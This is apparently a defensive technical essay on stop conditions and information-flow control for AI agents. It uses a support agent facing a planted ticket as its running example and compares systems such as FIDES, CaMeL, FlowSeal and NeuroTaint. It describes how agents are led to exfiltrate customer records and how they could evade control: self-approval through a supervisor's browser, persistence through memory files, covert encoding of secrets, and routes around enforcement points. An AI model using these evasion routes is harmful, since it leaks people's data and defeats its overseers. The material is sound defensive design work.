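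### Subagents and saved files

When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent has to begin with a copy of the agent's record so that the same prohibitions apply to both.

The software also has to pass a subagent's record back to its parent. A subagent might read the customer table and return a summary to a parent that has read nothing sensitive. When the parent receives the summary, the software should combine the two records with the same three operations it uses after a read. It should do the same when agents that are already running exchange messages.

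This differs from the way permissions pass between agents. In Tallam's design, each agent in a delegation chain has less authority than the one that started it. That limits what a subagent can do, but it gives the parent no information about what the subagent has read.

*SafeFlow* provides some evidence that attacks succeed more often when labels don't pass from one agent to another. In one test, attacks succeeded in 22.8% of runs when only three of its seven labels passed between agents, compared with 12.7% when all seven did.

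A simpler option is to give all the agents on a task one shared record. This removes the risk that the software misses a message between them, but one subagent's sensitive read then restricts all the others. That is probably acceptable for the support agent, since most tickets are short and concern one customer. A large research task with dozens of subagents would need separate records and reliable tracking of messages. A gateway alone may not provide that tracking, and Millstone and colleagues state that theirs doesn't secure messages between agents.

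Saved files need the same treatment. For this algorithm, a file needs the flag and the recipient list as well as a stored level like ADEPT-50's, or a later session could send one customer's details to another. Similarly, the Compositor lets a session start at a chosen level, which could come from a parent agent or a saved file, but the published algorithm has no matching input for the transmission prohibition.

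If an agent adds text to an existing file, the software should combine the file's label with the session record. The software must also label files that the agent writes through commands, even though a tool gateway may not detect those writes. One solution is to apply the session's final record to every file in its working folder. The software must likewise restore the records for notes that the agent keeps for future sessions and for old conversations that a user reopens.

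Some internal systems can't store a label. If the support agent pastes customer data into a wiki page and the wiki keeps only the text, the next session to read the page will treat it as an ordinary internal document. The gateway should block writes to these systems after a sensitive read, even though nobody outside the company can see the page yet.

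## What happens when the stop fires and how work resumes

After the enforcement point blocks the email in the bad session, the agent still has 4,000 customers' records in its context and can try to send them another way. If a message was stopped by mistake, a customer is still waiting for an answer. The company has to decide what the agent may do after the first block, who can release the blocked message, and how to finish the task if nobody releases it.

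### Four responses

The system can refuse one call, remove every outbound tool for the rest of the session, hold the message for approval, or end the session and revoke its credentials. None of these recovers data the agent has already sent.

| Response | Effect on a leak | Effect on unfinished work | If the agent tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | That message stays inside | The agent can carry on with the task | It may find an outbound route that the rule doesn't cover |
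| Remove outbound tools | No listed tool can send, but a program that is already running might | The agent can finish internal work and save a draft reply | It has no tool to call, though it may look for a route through a command |
| Hold for approval | Nothing leaves unless the approver makes a mistake | The message waits for a decision | It can fill the approver's queue with requests |
| End the session and revoke credentials | The session can send nothing more once both steps take effect | The work is lost unless the software saves it | The same ticket may start a new session that repeats the attempt |

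Refusing the action is enough for an honest mistake, as long as the error message is clear. FlowSeal's advice to rewrite without the protected data would be misleading here, because a stop condition doesn't depend on the text and the agent might try fifty rewordings. The error should state that outside email is unavailable for the rest of the session and that a person can review the draft. Staff need more detail than the agent does. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends that operators know which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Otherwise, people move their work to less controlled systems.

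Removing blocked tools from the model's list saves the agent from making calls that can't succeed. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that offers the model only the tools its permissions cover. The enforcement point should still check every call, because the model may call a removed tool by name.

For the support agent, the response could depend on what triggered the stop. If a ticket about a gift led the agent to open two customers' records, the system can hold the reply for a supervisor. After an export of 4,000 records, the system should remove the outbound tools, alert the security team and set the ticket aside so that the ticket doesn't start another session. If the agent has read a credential, the system should end the session and the company should replace the credential.

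### Stopping the work and revoking the access

Ending a session may not end the agent's access, because another service may still hold a valid token. Revoking a credential also doesn't stop work already under way, so OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations.

Suppose the support agent has started a script that copies customer records using a database token valid for an hour. If the company ends the session but leaves the token valid, the script may keep copying. If it revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent can still email the records in its context, because the email tool has its own credential. The company has to stop both the agent and the script, and revoke both credentials.

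A credential broker, a trusted service that issues short-lived tokens, can refuse to issue new ones. Tokens it has already issued keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority that the problem affects. That is possible only if each session has its own tokens. If all the support agent's sessions share one database password, revoking it halts replies to every customer.

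The responders then have to find out whether any data left. The log should record whether the system blocked each attempt to send data, since the company may have to notify 4,000 customers if an attempt succeeded and none if all were blocked.

### A check before the call or an order after it

A stop condition blocks the email before it leaves, while a stop order takes effect only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

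OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, is a system for issuing stop orders to models on the company's own research infrastructure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describes how it works:

1. Before a job starts, its software requests an identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier with the request.
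3. The software running the model asks Control Room for permission before it fulfils the request.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission.

OpenAI says a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop it. It attributes the delay to a cache, which lets the system handle many requests without looking up every permission again. The 35 seconds don't include the time spent noticing the problem and deciding to act.

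If the support agent sent one email per second, each with the details of 100 customers, it could leak a large share of the export during the delay:

> 35 emails × 100 customers = 3,500 customers

If the whole export were in one attachment, all 4,000 records would leave in the first email, and the order to stop would come too late however quickly it took effect.

Control Room also checks before each request, but only whether someone has stopped the job, not what the job has read. The cached permission is acceptable for that purpose. A stop condition can't rely on a permission that is 35 seconds old, because the export and the email may be two seconds apart. It has to check the latest session record.

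The company still needs a way to issue stop orders, since a rule about outbound actions doesn't cover an agent that deletes records or sends data through a channel the rule doesn't list. An order that only halts model output may leave a script running, so the order should also close the session's network access.

### What a release covers

A supervisor's release should cover only one message to named recipients. If the supervisor could switch the stop off to send a reply to one customer, the agent could also send the next email, which might contain the export.

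The approval also has to apply to the exact text that the supervisor saw. L3M has a similar rule for files that control how software is built. When a person approves such a file, L3M stores a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, and any later edit withdraws the approval. The enforcement point could treat an email the same way:

```
a release covers a call only if:
    release.session    = call.session
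    release.tool       = call.tool
    release.recipients = call.recipients
    release.hash       = hash(subject, body, attachments)
    now                < release.expires
    release.used       = false
```

The software marks the release as used before it sends the email, so two calls made at the same moment can't both use it. The session record doesn't change, and the next outside email needs its own release. The message should contain the file itself rather than a link to a shared file, because someone could change a linked file after the approval without changing the hash.

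OpenAI prefers giving an agent time-limited permission to expanding its authority permanently, and recommends evaluating the task again after an approved exception. For the support agent, a release might expire 15 minutes after approval. If nobody answers a request, it should lapse and nothing should be sent. In L3M, unattended sessions likewise reject a disputed call by default.

The approver should be responsible for the data and not be the person who gave the agent the task. Otherwise a dishonest employee could approve his own request. A support supervisor might release a reply that involves two customers, while anything larger goes to the customer-data team. Nobody should release a credential, because the company can issue the recipient a separate one with only the access they need.

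### Why the model can't grant it

The model has read the attacker's ticket, so if text in the ticket can get it to send the records, other text can get it to approve sending them. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, state as a condition of their defence that the model cannot clear its own outputs. Eisenach and colleagues apply a broader rule, separation of duties, under which whoever can author an action may not also authorise it. The enforcement point should also reject approvals that arrive through the agent's tools, because an agent that operates a supervisor's browser, for example, could open the approval page and approve its own action.

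After the trigger, a second model could recommend refusing a call or point out a safer method, but its approval shouldn't count as a release. L3M gives a reviewing model the proposed call and the agent's stated reason, and the reviewer judges the call safe or risky. The agent can then keep the call, withdraw it or choose a less risky method. A person decides only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange. People are asked fewer questions this way, but a call that both models accept goes ahead without a human decision. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason can omit the private data that a request carries, and they don't treat this review as a security boundary.

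Ordinary software can grant some releases. Besides explicit approval, Zha and Wang accept several procedures outside the model, including fixed validation rules and extraction of a limited set of values. For the gift ticket, software could take the delivery date from the database and place it in a standard message to the buyer. The agent would choose only which standard message to send, and the software would check the recipient and the order number, so no supervisor would have to read the message.

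### Two approval screens

An approval protects the data only if the approver can see what will leave. Suppose the bad session produces this request:

> **The support agent needs your approval**
>
> Send email for ticket 5821
>
> Reason: The customer asked for their order information.
>
> [Approve] [Deny]

This screen invites a mistake. The reason came from the agent, which may have taken it from the ticket, and the screen shows neither the recipient nor the attachment. To a supervisor it looks like the routine replies that the agent sends all day. OpenAI recommends that reviewers see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not merely the name of a familiar service. Following that advice, the same request could look like this:

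> **Blocked: an email with data about 4,000 customers**
>
> To: an address outside the company that matches no customer record
>
> Attachment: orders.csv, with 4,000 rows of names, addresses and orders [Open]
>
> Source: customer database, exported six minutes ago
>
> Task: ticket 5821, written by someone outside the company
>
> If sent, this email cannot be recalled. Only the customer-data team can release it.
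>
> [Keep blocked] [Report to security]

The software, not the agent, must supply every line. It takes the source and the number of customers from the session's log, and the recipient and attachment from the call. The supervisor has no approve button, because the customer-data team decides whether to approve a release of this size.

The number of records the agent has read may differ from the number in the message. If the agent encodes the export, the software may find no names in the attachment. The screen should then show that the session read 4,000 records and that the software couldn't read the attachment, because showing only "0 records found" would be worse than showing nothing.

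Even a careful approver can miss some leaks, such as a password that the agent hides in the first letters of a polite reply about a parcel. So after a session has read a credential, the approver should not release any text that the agent wrote. OpenAI adds that approving an outgoing message does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted path, so the company running the agent should also limit what the agent can read.

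### Approval fatigue

A supervisor who approves the same harmless request all day may stop reading it. An attacker can encourage this approval fatigue by filing many tickets that cause false stops before the one that contains the attack. OpenAI's argument about website warnings and Landwehr's about routine downgrading of classified files are both good reasons to expect such fatigue, but neither gives an error rate that a company could apply to its own approvers.

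The company can measure how often supervisors wrongly approve requests by adding test requests that they should refuse, such as a reply addressed to the wrong customer. The software would discard the test email even if the supervisor approved it. If a supervisor approves 6 of 40 such requests, the observed error rate is 15%. Comparing the rate early and late in a shift, or on quiet and busy days, would show whether fatigue is responsible. The tests need to be rare and varied, because a supervisor who learns to recognise them will pay attention only to them.

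The design can also reduce the number of decisions the supervisor has to make. A session should have at most one request waiting, and an edited draft should replace the earlier one. If the supervisor refuses, the agent shouldn't be able to submit a slightly different version every minute. It also helps to handle false stops and suspected attacks separately, so that a supervisor who sees gift tickets all day doesn't find the 4,000-record export in the same queue with the same button.

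### Resuming in a fresh session

A fresh session lets the agent finish ordinary work without a release. For the gift ticket, the agent could open only the buyer's record in the new session and reply to the buyer. The recipient's record stays out of the context, so the agent has nothing to reveal about that person.

Zha and Wang use this principle in their defence against agent worms, which are planted instructions that spread from one agent to another. After an agent reads untrusted text, their system lets it summarise and analyse, but denies high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The agent regains those capabilities only after a context reset or a clearance procedure outside the model. Their rule guards against harmful incoming text, but a stop condition also needs a reset, because in both cases nobody can tell which parts of the earlier context will influence the model's next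 action.

A restart alone doesn't guarantee an empty context. In Zha and Wang's attacks on three agent frameworks, planted text caused the agent to save that text in a file that the framework loaded on a schedule. The text survived restarts and spread through chains of three agents. Similarly, if the first session saves the customer data export in its memory file, the second session may load it automatically and email it.

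The new session must therefore start without:

- the earlier conversation or any summary of it
- notes, memory and files that the agent wrote, unless they keep their labels and raise the new session's record when it reads them
- browser pages, programs and query results that are still open
- credentials, download links and unused releases from the earlier session

The daily total of customers and any hold on the ticket must carry over to the new session. Software should start that session with the ticket number and a task chosen from a fixed list. The agent must not be able to write the opening message, because it could put the customer data in it.

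Zha and Wang also propose a check for long-term memory. The agent may suggest an entry, but the system loads it into later sessions only if it has an approved format, comes from an allowed source, applies within an allowed scope, carries limited authority and expires within a set time. These five tests keep out planted instructions, but a customer's address could pass them all, so a stop condition needs a sixth test, for sensitivity. Labels must also follow the file itself, not just its name, or an agent could clear a label by renaming the file.

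They applied the defence to one of the three frameworks and reported that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. They gave no figures for false stops or delay. Their proof that worms can't persist depends on the system checking every relevant read and action, and on labels lasting across sessions.

Rewinding a session to a point before the sensitive read could save more of its work. L3M logs each agent's conversation and can rewind it, removing later messages from the model's view and restoring files that the agent changed. The company could restore the earlier session record at the same time, but only if nothing from after the read remains. Rewinding can't recall a message sent to another agent or a file that has left the machine. Forking, L3M's term for copying the current conversation into a new agent, doesn't reset the session, because the new agent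 inherits what the first one read.

### Passing an answer instead of the data

Sometimes the new session needs a fact from the sensitive data. One way to supply it is to let a separate reader see the data and return an answer from a short list.

L3M has an isolated reader of this kind, which its paper presents as protection against planted instructions. A program gives a web page to a new agent that has no access to the network or the main agent's files, and asks it one question, such as whether a bug report describes a fault in a particular component. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the main agent, and treats any other reply, failure or timeout as "unclear". Instructions planted in the page can still make the reader give a wrong answer, but they can't reach the main agent.

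With three possible answers, the page can exert at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of influence per question, provided the timing reveals nothing more. The same count works in the other direction. Suppose the reader can see a secret and the agent receiving its answers can send email. A reader that an attacker has taken over could use the three words as digits, so that a 128-bit key would need:

> 128 ÷ log₂ 3 ≈ 80.8, so 81 answers

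An attacker who chooses the questions can get the key from an honest reader in 128 answers by asking about one bit at a time. Fixing the questions in advance prevents that but doesn't stop a reader that ignores them, so the software also has to limit the number of answers. A limit of 10 per session isn't enough, because nine sessions could together reveal the key. The software has to count the answers about each secret across all sessions.

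The method works much better against bulk theft. At 100 bytes per customer, 4,000 records contain up to 3.2 million bits, and sending them uncompressed would take about two million answers. A limit that makes no practical difference to customer service would make that theft very slow. It makes more sense to keep a credential away from the reader altogether.

Three words are often too few for useful work. Eisenach and colleagues also analyse a pair of agents in which one reads private data and has no network, while the other has network access and receives only messages from the first. If S is the private data, M the messages, E everything the second agent sends out and Z the public information, then:

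> I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The first term is the amount of information about the private data in everything that leaves. It can't exceed the information in the handover messages, and k bytes can hold at most 8k bits. A 100-byte handover message can therefore reveal at most 800 bits, enough for about one customer's record or six 128-bit keys, however much the second agent sends.

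The limit holds only if every other route between the two agents is closed, including shared files and the number or timing of messages. The software must also pad the messages to a fixed length, because varying lengths can convey information. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on this channel, so a company using the design would have to add one.

### Restarting after an attack

A fresh session is enough after a false stop, but restarting the agent immediately after an attempted theft of 4,000 records would expose it to the same ticket again.

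In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary US guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which it calls super intelligence agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

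The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes prompt injection, because an action directed by an adversary does not count as uninstructed. The planted ticket would therefore fall outside the definition. If the support agent was blocked and found a way around the enforcement point without being told to, that could be a control incident. The company should record which of these happened, because a planted ticket calls for better ticket handling, while an uninstructed workaround calls for a closer look at the agent.

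National Law Review recommends shutting down affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, revoking the credentials they accessed and keeping a record of rejected tool calls. Before a restart, the organisation should confirm that its monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown controls work, then check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

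In the support agent's case, the company should set aside the ticket and any others with similar text, and search earlier sessions for messages that were sent. It can then replay the ticket in a test copy with invented customer records and a mail server that delivers nothing. If the agent was able to attempt the email only because exporting the data was so easy, the company might also limit the size of exports. A named person should decide when the agent may restart and record the remaining risk.

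## What the stop costs legitimate work

A strict stop condition blocks the good session because the agent reads a private record before it writes to an outsider. The session record's list of permitted recipients makes an exception for a simple reply, but many other jobs also need private data before an outside message:

| Tasks that a strict stop blocks | Similar tasks that lose nothing |
|---|---|
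| Send a supplier last month's order totals | Summarise the month's orders for a manager |
| Book a hotel using an employee's travel file | Compare hotel prices online, then open the travel file |
| Search the web for an error found in private code | Read public documentation, then change the private code |
| Tell a courier where to redeliver a parcel | Read the courier's public notices, then open the order |

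In the tasks on the right, the agent either stays inside the company's systems or finishes its outside work before it reads sensitive data. An agent can sometimes avoid a stop by reordering its steps, but it often doesn't know what to search for until it has read the private file.

A ban on combinations of tools blocks even tasks that finish their outbound actions before accessing sensitive data. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) proposes that an agent with database access should not also be able to send external email or make external web requests during the same task. Noyan concedes that such bans disrupt ordinary work if they don't distinguish internal web addresses from public ones, because companies often combine database reads with requests to internal services. The paper leaves measuring how much work the design blocks to a later study.

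The same work offers a way to find false stops in advance. A language model wrote 600 plausible requests for employees of a fictional company, without seeing the list of permissions. A second pass labelled the permissions each request needed. In the first version, this turned up 46 cases where a department's limits ruled out a permission the work required, and all 46 requests were plausible. After Noyan revised the limits and the company's policy, three cases remained. The support agent's company could do the same with old tickets, which would be better evidence than invented requests.

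### Why long sessions lose more

The session record only tightens, so each further read is another chance to trigger the stop. Suppose each read has an independent 5% chance of opening a sensitive source. The chance that the stop is in force after *n* reads is then:

> 1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 23% after five reads, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. This is a good reason for the support agent to start a new session for each ticket. If one session handled a morning's tickets, the second customer's record would block every later reply.

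In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this build-up, known as label creep, in simulated teams of agents. They generated random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, shared them among five agents, and marked one call in each task as sensitive. Any agent that received sensitive context kept the label from then on. They measured loss as the share of calls that either brought in sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

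The study compared each team with an ideal one, in which agents that needed each other's results could always communicate directly. The extra loss relative to this ideal grew as tasks got longer, because messages that passed through other agents labelled those agents too. In a separate test with four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the loss. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the loss. Using more agents also reduced it, but in the best-connected teams the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

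Gregory and colleagues conclude that rearranging agents can't remove the loss, so a system also needs some form of release. They didn't run a language model, and they counted labelled calls rather than blocked ones. A labelled call that saves an internal file would still go ahead, so their measure overstates the work that a stop condition would block.

### What the block rates count

Schneider and colleagues counted how many combinations of tools the Compositor's check before a session would reject. They did this for the 16 security policies in their catalogue, and for the 32 tools that those policies govern:

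| Combination | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 535 of 560 (95.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 704 of 992 (71.0%) | 322 of 992 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,499 of 4,960 (90.7%) | 2,350 of 4,960 (47.4%) |

Clearance mode is the stricter default. Tools have lower rates because several tools share a policy, and the Compositor always permits a pair of tools with the same policy.

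These percentages measure blocked pairs, not failed tasks. The support agent needs one pair, the database query and email, which is less than 1% of the 120. Both modes block it because email is incompatible with all 15 other policies, so every reply that depends on a customer's record would fail. Other blocked pairs may not affect legitimate work, since few people would need to combine, for example, an air-gapped laboratory with Slack.

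The rates also depend on how many of the catalogue's policies are at each of the four sensitivity levels. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 rejected pairs failed because the two policies had different levels. If all 16 policies had the same level, every pair would pass that check. With four policies at each level, 96 of the 120 pairs (80%) would fail it.

Schneider and colleagues expect blocks to be rare when people assign the right levels, and they suggest splitting a blocked workflow into smaller ones. Neither helps much with customer service. The customer database is sensitive and the email goes outside the organization, so even with correct levels, an agent that has read the database can't send the email. Splitting the work into a reading session and a sending session leaves the sending session without the order details, unless something transfers them.

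### When a false stop can't be undone

Schneider and colleagues argue for over-blocking because a company can notice and correct it but can't undo a leak. That reasoning holds for the export of 4,000 records. The company couldn't get the addresses back once they were sent, but a supervisor could send a delayed reply the same afternoon.

The argument for stopping outbound actions is weaker when a message is urgent. Suppose a customer writes at four o'clock to correct the address on a parcel that leaves at five, and the agent has to tell an outside warehouse. If a supervisor doesn't release the agent's message until six, the parcel will already have left for the wrong address. A pharmacy's agent that can't warn patients about a recalled medicine could cause irreversible harm. Some leaks, on the other hand, can be repaired, as when a company replaces a leaked password before anyone uses it.

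Over-blocking is hard to notice because the log shows each refused call but not the work that employees stopped giving the agent because it kept failing. Blocking first is still a sensible default for bulk exports and medical records. Urgent messages need a route that works within minutes, such as having ordinary software fill in and send a fixed template.

### The cost of 121 reviews a day

Suppose the support agent runs 1,000 sessions a day under a rule that blocks all outside email once it has read any customer's record. Most tickets ask about delivery charges or returns, and the agent can answer them without opening a record. The stop catches 120 legitimate sessions and one attack. If a supervisor spends two minutes on each, the reviews take about four hours:

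> 121 reviews × 2 minutes = 242 minutes

Over an eight-hour shift, a request arrives every four minutes, and only one of the day's 121 is an attack. The company now adds a rule that a person's own data may go to that person, at the address in their record. This clears 100 of the legitimate sessions:

> 21 reviews × 2 minutes = 42 minutes

The remaining 20 false stops are cases that involve a second person, such as gifts and redeliveries. The attack still reaches the supervisor because the attacker's address isn't in the records, and it is now one of 21 requests. Having fewer false stops also saves customers more time than it saves staff, since a reply blocked at ten in the evening may wait until morning for a two-minute review.

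The example makes the stop look better than it would in practice, because real attacks are probably much rarer than one a day. At one attack a year, the strict rule causes 43,800 false stops for each attack it blocks. If each false stop costs the company $5 in staff time and delay, the total is $219,000, or about $55 for each of the 4,000 customers whose records the rule protects. The own-data rule cuts this to 7,300 false stops and $36,500, or about $9 per customer. It doesn't weaken protection against this attack, so the company should add it before trying anything more complicated.

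### FIDES hides data from the model

The main technical response to over-blocking is to label individual values instead of the whole session. If an agent reads a customer's record and then searches for a courier's public notices, a session-wide label blocks the search even when the query contains nothing from the record. With a label on each value, the software could check only the data in the outgoing request.

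Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this by keeping sensitive values out of the model's context. To email a customer their delivery date, it would work like this:

1. The database result arrives with a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which shows whether an outsider could have tampered with it.
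2. If the result would make the context's own label stricter, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model writes the email with that name in place of the date.
4. The software swaps in the real date and checks its label against the recipient.
5. If the customer may read the date, the email goes out.

The model never saw the date, so the context keeps its old label and the agent can still search the web afterwards.

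This is enough when the same sequence of tool calls completes the task whatever the data contains, which Costa and colleagues call a data-independent task. But to answer a complaint, the agent has to know what the complaint is about. It can open the variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label. Or it can ask a second model, like L3M's isolated reader, that answers only in a fixed format. The company's policy can treat that answer as less sensitive than the full text.

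Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks that include planted text meant to misdirect them. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, hiding data made it 6.3% worse than the basic agent. The basic agent in the first comparison must therefore have faced the same checks, so the gains show how many more tasks an agent can complete by hiding data once a company enforces a policy, not how many tasks enforcement prevents.

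The FIDES policy did worse in a later test, in which Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce it on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 62.5% under their own policy, which tracks where data came from. Attacks succeeded in less than 1% of runs under either policy, so the stricter FIDES policy reduced task completion by 29 percentage points and added almost no safety. However, FORGE enforced only the policy, and the full FIDES agent, with its hidden variables, might have completed more tasks.

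### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL sets the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. Tallam explains that the trusted request determines the order of the steps and where data may flow. One model receives only that request and writes a short program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the values against the policy before each tool call. If the program needs something from free text, such as an order number in an email, a second model without tools extracts it.

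In 2025, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is modest, but the design suits an assistant that takes instructions from its owner much better than it suits the support agent. The support agent's trusted request is only "answer ticket 5821". The customer's request is in the text of the ticket, which CaMeL keeps away from the planning model.

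Later work has found it harder to preserve legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested an agent with some of CaMeL's policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Realistic tasks remained possible under the information-flow rules, but certain classes of task needed weaker defences, and the design requires the developer to state each of these exceptions explicitly. The comparison also revealed gaps in CaMeL's own defences.

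*SPA*, which also plans first, reports a much larger loss. In its best configuration, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without flow control and 29.0% with it. Flow control stopped the four attacks that had succeeded without it, all on banking tasks, and no attack succeeded in 949 runs with it on. Most of the rejected plans failed an integrity check, typically because they passed untrusted text to a tool that required trusted input. A stop triggered only by sensitive reads has no integrity check, so it would avoid much of this loss but would also give up the protection the check provides.

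*Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits the authority that agents pass to one another, measured a loss between those two. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion on AgentDojo fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and 8.6 under an interactive version. The models and policies differ too much between these studies to rank the systems by their losses.

AgentDojo probably also understates how much legitimate work a rule disrupts when it lasts for a whole session. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their evaluation partly because its tasks end soon after the agent reads something and acts on it. If an agent loses its email tool at the last step, little work remains to be disrupted. They also point out that frontier models now resist the benchmark's planted instructions without any defence, so tests with newer models can show the work lost to enforcement but hardly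 any of the benefit.

### FlowSeal checks each message

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that compares outgoing messages with protected records, works like this:

1. The company registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. When a tool result contains a registered record, the software adds that record to a list for the session. A summary inherits the restrictions of every record behind it.
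3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the software looks up the recipient. Messages to trusted recipients go out, and messages to banned ones don't.
4. For anyone else, a separate model receives only the listed records and the proposed message, and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
5. After a block, the agent can rewrite the message or ask the data's owner for consent.

The evaluation also replaced the separate model with a fixed answer, which amounts to a direct comparison with a plain stop condition. The leaks in this table come from an attack that invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared page:

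| What happens to a message for an unknown recipient | Legitimate tasks completed | Sensitive items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| The separate model checks it | 72.4% | 0.5% |
| The software always blocks it | 0% | 1.3% |
| The software always allows it | 79.4% | 24.9% |

A strict stop condition always blocks, and it left the agent unable to finish any legitimate task. The test setup guaranteed this, since every recipient was unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for consent. Even so, the result shows how much legitimate work depends on having some exception. With the separate model, the completion rate was close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-only defence, and the leak rate stayed between 0% and 3.3% across all the attacks.

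The legitimate tasks in that comparison asked for general advice and never required sensitive data to leave. The good session does require it, so a second test is more relevant. In that test, sharing the data was the right result and the owner consented whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, while prompt-based defences completed between 61% and 86%. FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often, so it seems to have given up on many requests that the owner would have approved. A company could avoid some of these failures by applying the own-data rule and registering each customer in advance as a permitted recipient of their own record.

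FlowSeal added $0.017 to the $0.092 cost of a run and 37% to the running time, partly because the agent had to retry after each block. This is cheap compared with two minutes of a supervisor's time. The more serious objection is that a "SAFE" verdict from a separate model lifts the stop. That model doesn't see the attacker's conversation, but it can miss a paraphrase or a fact split across several messages. FlowSeal's threat model also excludes prompt injection, so its results don't cover the planted ticket. For the support agent, such a model is more useful for catching mistakes than for letting the agent use an email tool while 4,000 records are in its context.

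### Guessing what influenced the model

Labels on individual values are easy to justify while the data stays in a variable, because software can follow each value as an ordinary program copies it from one named place to another. A language model computes each word from the whole context and leaves no such trail. After it has read a customer's record, a ticket and a web page in one context, it is hard to tell which of them a sentence came from. For example, "Your parcel is on its way" might come from the order record or be a polite guess.

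If the software assumes, as FORGE does, that every output depends on everything the model has read, it is back to a session-wide label and all its false stops. If it assumes less, it has to estimate what influenced the output. *Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a system that makes this estimate from the log after a run has finished. Its authors built it to trace untrusted text, but the same tests could apply to sensitive data. It tries them in order, starting with the cheapest:

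- **A planted marker.** The software adds a unique code to each source's result and looks for that code in later tool calls.
- **Shared wording.** It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, and normally counts a match if this is at least 15% of the shorter text.
- **Shared meaning.** It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are, which can catch a paraphrase.
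- **Shared fragments.** It compares a long source piece by piece, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.
- **Influence without copying.** If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source said something neutral.

The last test covers cases where a source changes what the agent does without appearing in the message. It relies on one model to judge what another model would have done, and the judging model also provides the confidence score.

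NeuroTaint's developers also wrote the 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to tool call. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows, while FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 flows. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because the test used it only to detect paths between labelled tools, without the hidden variables that are its main idea. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which account for 40 of its misses.

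Suppose the company used NeuroTaint to clear false stops, of which 20 remain each day after the own-data rule. At the benchmark's rate of 16 false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios, it would clear about 18 of the 20 and save about 36 minutes a day. It would also release 6.5% of attacks even if attackers didn't adapt, and they would. Ten of the 13 misses involved data that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or stored and retrieved later, and an attacker can plant text that tells the agent to do either. It would be safer to use NeuroTaint's scores to sort the supervisor's queue, so that the messages most closely tied to sensitive records come first and every message still waits for a person to review it.

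## Testing whether the stop holds

A stop condition may rarely block legitimate work because it is well designed or because it isn't working at all. A security team can check by running both legitimate tasks and tasks that would leak data on a copy of the support agent's system, and recording what gets out. The copy should use the live system's agent software, gateway and labels, but with invented customers and no route to the internet. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested three agent platforms as a user would run them, because a purpose-built imitation may fail in ways the real platforms would not.

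### Marked data and controlled receivers

The team plants a different marker, an invented value that appears nowhere else, in each sensitive source. If a marker turns up outside, the team knows which source leaked. The customer database needs one marker per customer so the team can count how many customers' data got out. A planted password should unlock nothing, like the fake secret Rahman and Kim used.

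Markers should resemble the data around them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, used random 128-bit values as markers. In a customer's record, an unusual street name would work better, because a scan could mistake a random value for a password and stop the session for the wrong reason.

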